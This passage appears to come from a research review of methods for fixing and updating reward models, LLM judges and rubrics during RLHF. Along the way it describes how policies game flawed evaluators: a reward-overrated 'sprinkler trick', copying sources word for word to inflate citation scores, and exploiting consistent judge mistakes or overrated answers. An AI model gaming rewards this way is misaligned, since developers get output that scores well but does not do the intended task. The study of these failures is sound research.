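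Suppose the original reward gives the sprinkler trick 10 points and the honest attempt 6, but a person prefers the honest attempt. The correction could raise the honest attempt's score or lower the trick's. The training loss penalises changes to the preferred attempt's score, so the correction mostly lowers the trick's. The loss also penalises changes to the scores of pairs that the original reward already ranked correctly. These penalties weaken over time, in case the original reward has other faults.

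The other tests involved setting pandemic restrictions, giving insulin to a patient with diabetes and controlling self-driving cars on a motorway. The researchers generated the preferences from known true rewards and ran each test three times. By the end of all four tests, the method had matched or beaten every alternative, including learning a reward from preferences alone. Its advantage was statistically significant in at least one round of every test except the one with cars.

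Some of the alternatives got worse as they received more preferences, because small changes in the reward could cause large changes in the policy's behaviour. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues found that their method also became much less stable when they replaced its loss with an ordinary preference loss. This suggests that an update should change only the parts of a reward that the new evidence contradicts. But even the final repaired reward could fail in the insulin test, where training on it for longer eventually made the policy worse.

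The original rewards were faulty because their designers had overlooked something, not because a model had fitted noise. The same approach might suit a reward model with a few identifiable flaws, such as overrating mentions of goblins, but these experiments didn't include such a model.

### Judges that revise their own instructions

Developers can change how a judge works without retraining it by changing its written instructions. In *Becoming Experienced Judges* (Jwa, Ahn and colleagues, 2026), the judge updates its own instructions as it works through a set of cases. It keeps general notes on how to evaluate and uses them to write specific instructions for each pair of answers. After each verdict, it writes feedback on its own decision. It revises the notes after every four cases, without being told whether its verdicts were right.

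A version that needs less text first judges each pair in both orders using fixed instructions. It accepts the verdicts if they agree; otherwise, it writes new instructions for the pair and learns from the case. The researchers tested both versions with GPT-4.1 on questions about images. The table shows how often the judge chose the right answer in both orders, and how much text each method required.

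| Method | VL-RewardBench | Multimodal RewardBench | Relative cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed instructions | 52.9% | 74.7% | 1.0 |
| Majority of five verdicts | 53.7% | 76.9% | 5.0 |
| New instructions for each case, without learning | 52.9% | 74.2% | 2.5 |
| Learning from every case | 64.6% | 72.7% | 10.9 |
| Learning only from inconsistent cases | 64.8% | 80.8% | 3.9 |

Learning from every case used the most computation and, on one benchmark, did worse than not learning. The selective version did best on both benchmarks. But when the researchers scored each pair in only one order, learning from every case was more accurate on VL-RewardBench, at 74.5 per cent against 67.6. Much of the selective version's advantage therefore came from giving the same verdict in both orders.

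A consistent verdict can still be wrong. On VL-RewardBench, the judge chose the wrong answer in both orders for 27.2 per cent of pairs with fixed instructions, and for 29.2 per cent with selective learning. Selective learning never reconsiders a mistake that the judge makes in both orders, and it settles some inconsistent cases wrongly. Jwa and colleagues acknowledge that it can't detect consistent mistakes without correct labels. If developers use the judge to train a policy, the policy could learn to exploit those mistakes.

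The method also needs a capable judge. With Qwen3-VL-235B, a large open model, revising the notes often led to unusable instructions.

### Rubrics that change with the policy

A fixed rubric can draw too few distinctions between answers as well as too many. *Reward-Adaptive Co-Evolution of Policy and Rubric* (2026) measured how often a rubric gave every answer in a group the same score, which leaves GRPO with no update. This almost always happened because every answer met all the criteria. *EvoRubrics* (2026) describes how, early in training, a rubric can instead be so strict that nearly every answer scores low.

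*RARE* (2026), which trained models to write scripts, provides the clearest test of updating a rubric. At three points in training, the researchers made two copies of the policy. One continued with the original rubric, and the other used a version revised with evidence from the latest three training steps. Both copies received the same data in the same order. The revised rubric's average advantage in script quality grew from 0.12 points after 5 steps to 0.79 after 20. The gain didn't come from a change in how quality was measured, because that measure stayed fixed.

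*DR Tulu* (Shao, Asai and colleagues, 2025) used changing rubrics to train an 8-billion-parameter model that searches the web and writes long answers with citations. Before training, a language model wrote a permanent set of criteria for each question, usually using search results. During training, GPT-4.1 compared the latest answers from the model being trained and proposed more criteria. Some of these rewarded useful facts the model had found, and others penalised bad habits, such as copying sources word for word to get a better citation score.

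Reinforcement learning with these rubrics raised the model's scores on four benchmarks by 6.4 to 16 points. Those gains are from the whole reinforcement learning stage, so they don't show how much better rubrics updated during training are than fixed ones.

The method limits the number of extra criteria by dropping any that give all the answers the same score, then keeping those whose scores have the highest standard deviation. This rule could favour arbitrary distinctions because, as with reward variance, a large spread doesn't show that the answers differ in quality. If seven of eight answers meet a useful criterion, such as naming a drug's main side effect, the standard deviation is 0.33. If four of the eight use bullet points, a criterion that rewards bullet points has a standard deviation of 0.5 and ranks higher, even if the bullet points make the answers no better.

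*Reinforcing Chain-of-Thought Reasoning with Self-Evolving Rubrics* (2026) uses a stricter rule. The rule rewards the model for writing a criterion only if some answers meet it and others don't, and if meeting it correlates with reaching the correct final answer. This should remove many arbitrary criteria, but it requires questions with known answers, where a learned evaluator is least needed.

Removing criteria that every answer meets is also risky. If a developer drops "avoids nuts" because every recipe now avoids them, the rubric no longer penalises the policy for adding nuts later. *EvoRubric* (2026) reduces this risk by keeping a permanent set of basic criteria, along with a fixed grader and a fixed checker for new criteria. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of rubrics, similarly suggests permanent criteria for qualities such as factuality and safety,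 and changeable ones for finer details.

According to the survey, scores from different stages of training also become hard to compare when the rubric changes. A policy that scores 70 per cent on a harder rubric may be better than one that scored 80 per cent on an earlier version. Researchers lack a good way to tell whether a new rubric measures the quality of answers better or has overfitted to the current policy.

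### Can a policy spoil its own evaluator?

When developers retrain an evaluator on the policy's answers, the policy influences what the evaluator learns next. Gauthier, Bach and Jordan (2026), in *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF*, argue that this can create a harmful loop. The policy finds answers that the reward model overrates, and those answers dominate the new training data. Even if retraining corrects their scores, the policy may by then be producing other answers that the new reward model overrates.

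Ordinary training treats the reward model as fixed, so it ignores how today's answers will affect tomorrow's scores. The researchers calculate this missing effect and add it to the reward, which they call foresighted policy optimisation. In a simplified form,

corrected score = score − γ × (score − true quality) × s

Here γ sets the strength of the correction, and s measures how much training on an answer would change that answer's own score. Suppose γ is 0.1, and an answer with an s of 4 scores 5 but is truly worth 3. Its corrected score is 5 − 0.1 × 2 × 4 = 4.2. An accurately scored answer worth 4.5 would then rank above it.

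Developers don't know the true quality, so Gauthier and colleagues also propose an estimate based on the last two versions of the reward model. If an answer's score dropped from 5 to 4.4 between those versions, the older one probably overrated the answer and the newer one may still do so. The correction therefore lowers the score further.

This assumes that retraining moves scores towards the truth. If annotators overrate long answers, retraining will raise those answers' scores, and the estimated correction will raise them further.

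The researchers first tested the idea in a simulation where the true quality of each output was known. The reward model was a small neural network trained on only the 50 most recent examples. With ordinary retraining, the policy approached the best possible output and then drifted away, but it reached that output when the researchers applied the correction, which used the true quality.

Two simpler changes also largely prevented the collapse. One made the reward model's layers eight times as wide. The other kept all past examples, which brought the policy close to the best output, but keeping only the latest 500 did not reliably help. Similarly, Wolf and colleagues found that combining data from every round works best. A reward model that trains only on recent answers can stop giving low scores to older bad ones, which lets the policy exploit them again.

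The second test used a language model with 1 billion parameters. At each of 500 steps, the policy wrote eight answers and trained on the one with the highest score, with or without the correction. Another language model supplied the preferences in place of people. Qwen3.5-9B then compared the trained policies' answers to 817 questions.

| Correction | Won against ordinary retraining | Lost | Tied | Win rate without ties |
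|---|---|---|---|---|
| Using the true preferences | 440 | 256 | 121 | 63.2% |
| Estimated from score changes | 242 | 201 | 374 | 54.6% |

The first version had an unfair advantage because it used the true preferences when choosing each answer, and ordinary retraining did not. Developers could use only the second version, and its advantage was small. The reported p-value of 0.029 comes from a one-sided test, which checks only whether the correction helps. A two-sided test would give about 0.06. The experiment also trained only the reward model's final layer, and the simulation suggests that collapse is most likely when a reward model has limited capacity.

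These results are consistent with the gains from iterated training. In Wolf and colleagues' most successful version, the reward model kept all the old data and the policy restarted each round, so neither could drift as far. The version in which the policy never restarted did much worse. The risk of a harmful loop therefore seems to depend on how developers retrain the evaluator, and simple precautions may remove much of it.

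### Labels and computing power

The methods need different resources, and their published costs aren't directly comparable.

| Method | New preference labels during training | Main additional computation |
|---|---|---|
| Two reward models filtering labels | None | Training a second reward model |
| Iterated retraining | 1,000 per round in the tests | A new reward model and more policy training each round |
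| Reward repair | Some each round | More policy training each round |
| Judge learning from inconsistent cases | None | 3.9 times as much text as a fixed judge |
| Changing rubrics in DR Tulu | None | GPT-4.1 writing criteria and GPT-4.1-mini grading answers |
| Foresighted optimisation | Some at each update | One extra gradient calculation per answer |

Filtering labels is probably the easiest method to adopt, since it uses data developers already have. Four rounds of iterated training took Wolf and colleagues about 35 hours on one A100 processor, but their models were tiny by current standards. Shao and colleagues used 27,000 processor-hours for their final run, compared with 136 for the fine-tuning before it. Searching and writing answers may have taken up most of the final run's processor time, so we can't tell how much the changing rubrics added.

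Continuing to train an old evaluator takes less computation than starting again. However, the judges that Singh and colleagues updated this way were less accurate on newer solutions than judges retrained from scratch.

The studies of iterated retraining, reward repair and foresighted optimisation all used models or known rewards to supply the preferences, so they avoided what may be the largest expense, human labels. If a person needs three minutes to compare two answers, 1,000 labels take 50 hours, and the next round can't begin until the labels are ready. People also disagree about a quarter of the time, so each round would add new noise for the evaluator to fit. None of the studies measured whether retraining still helps when fresh labels come from people.
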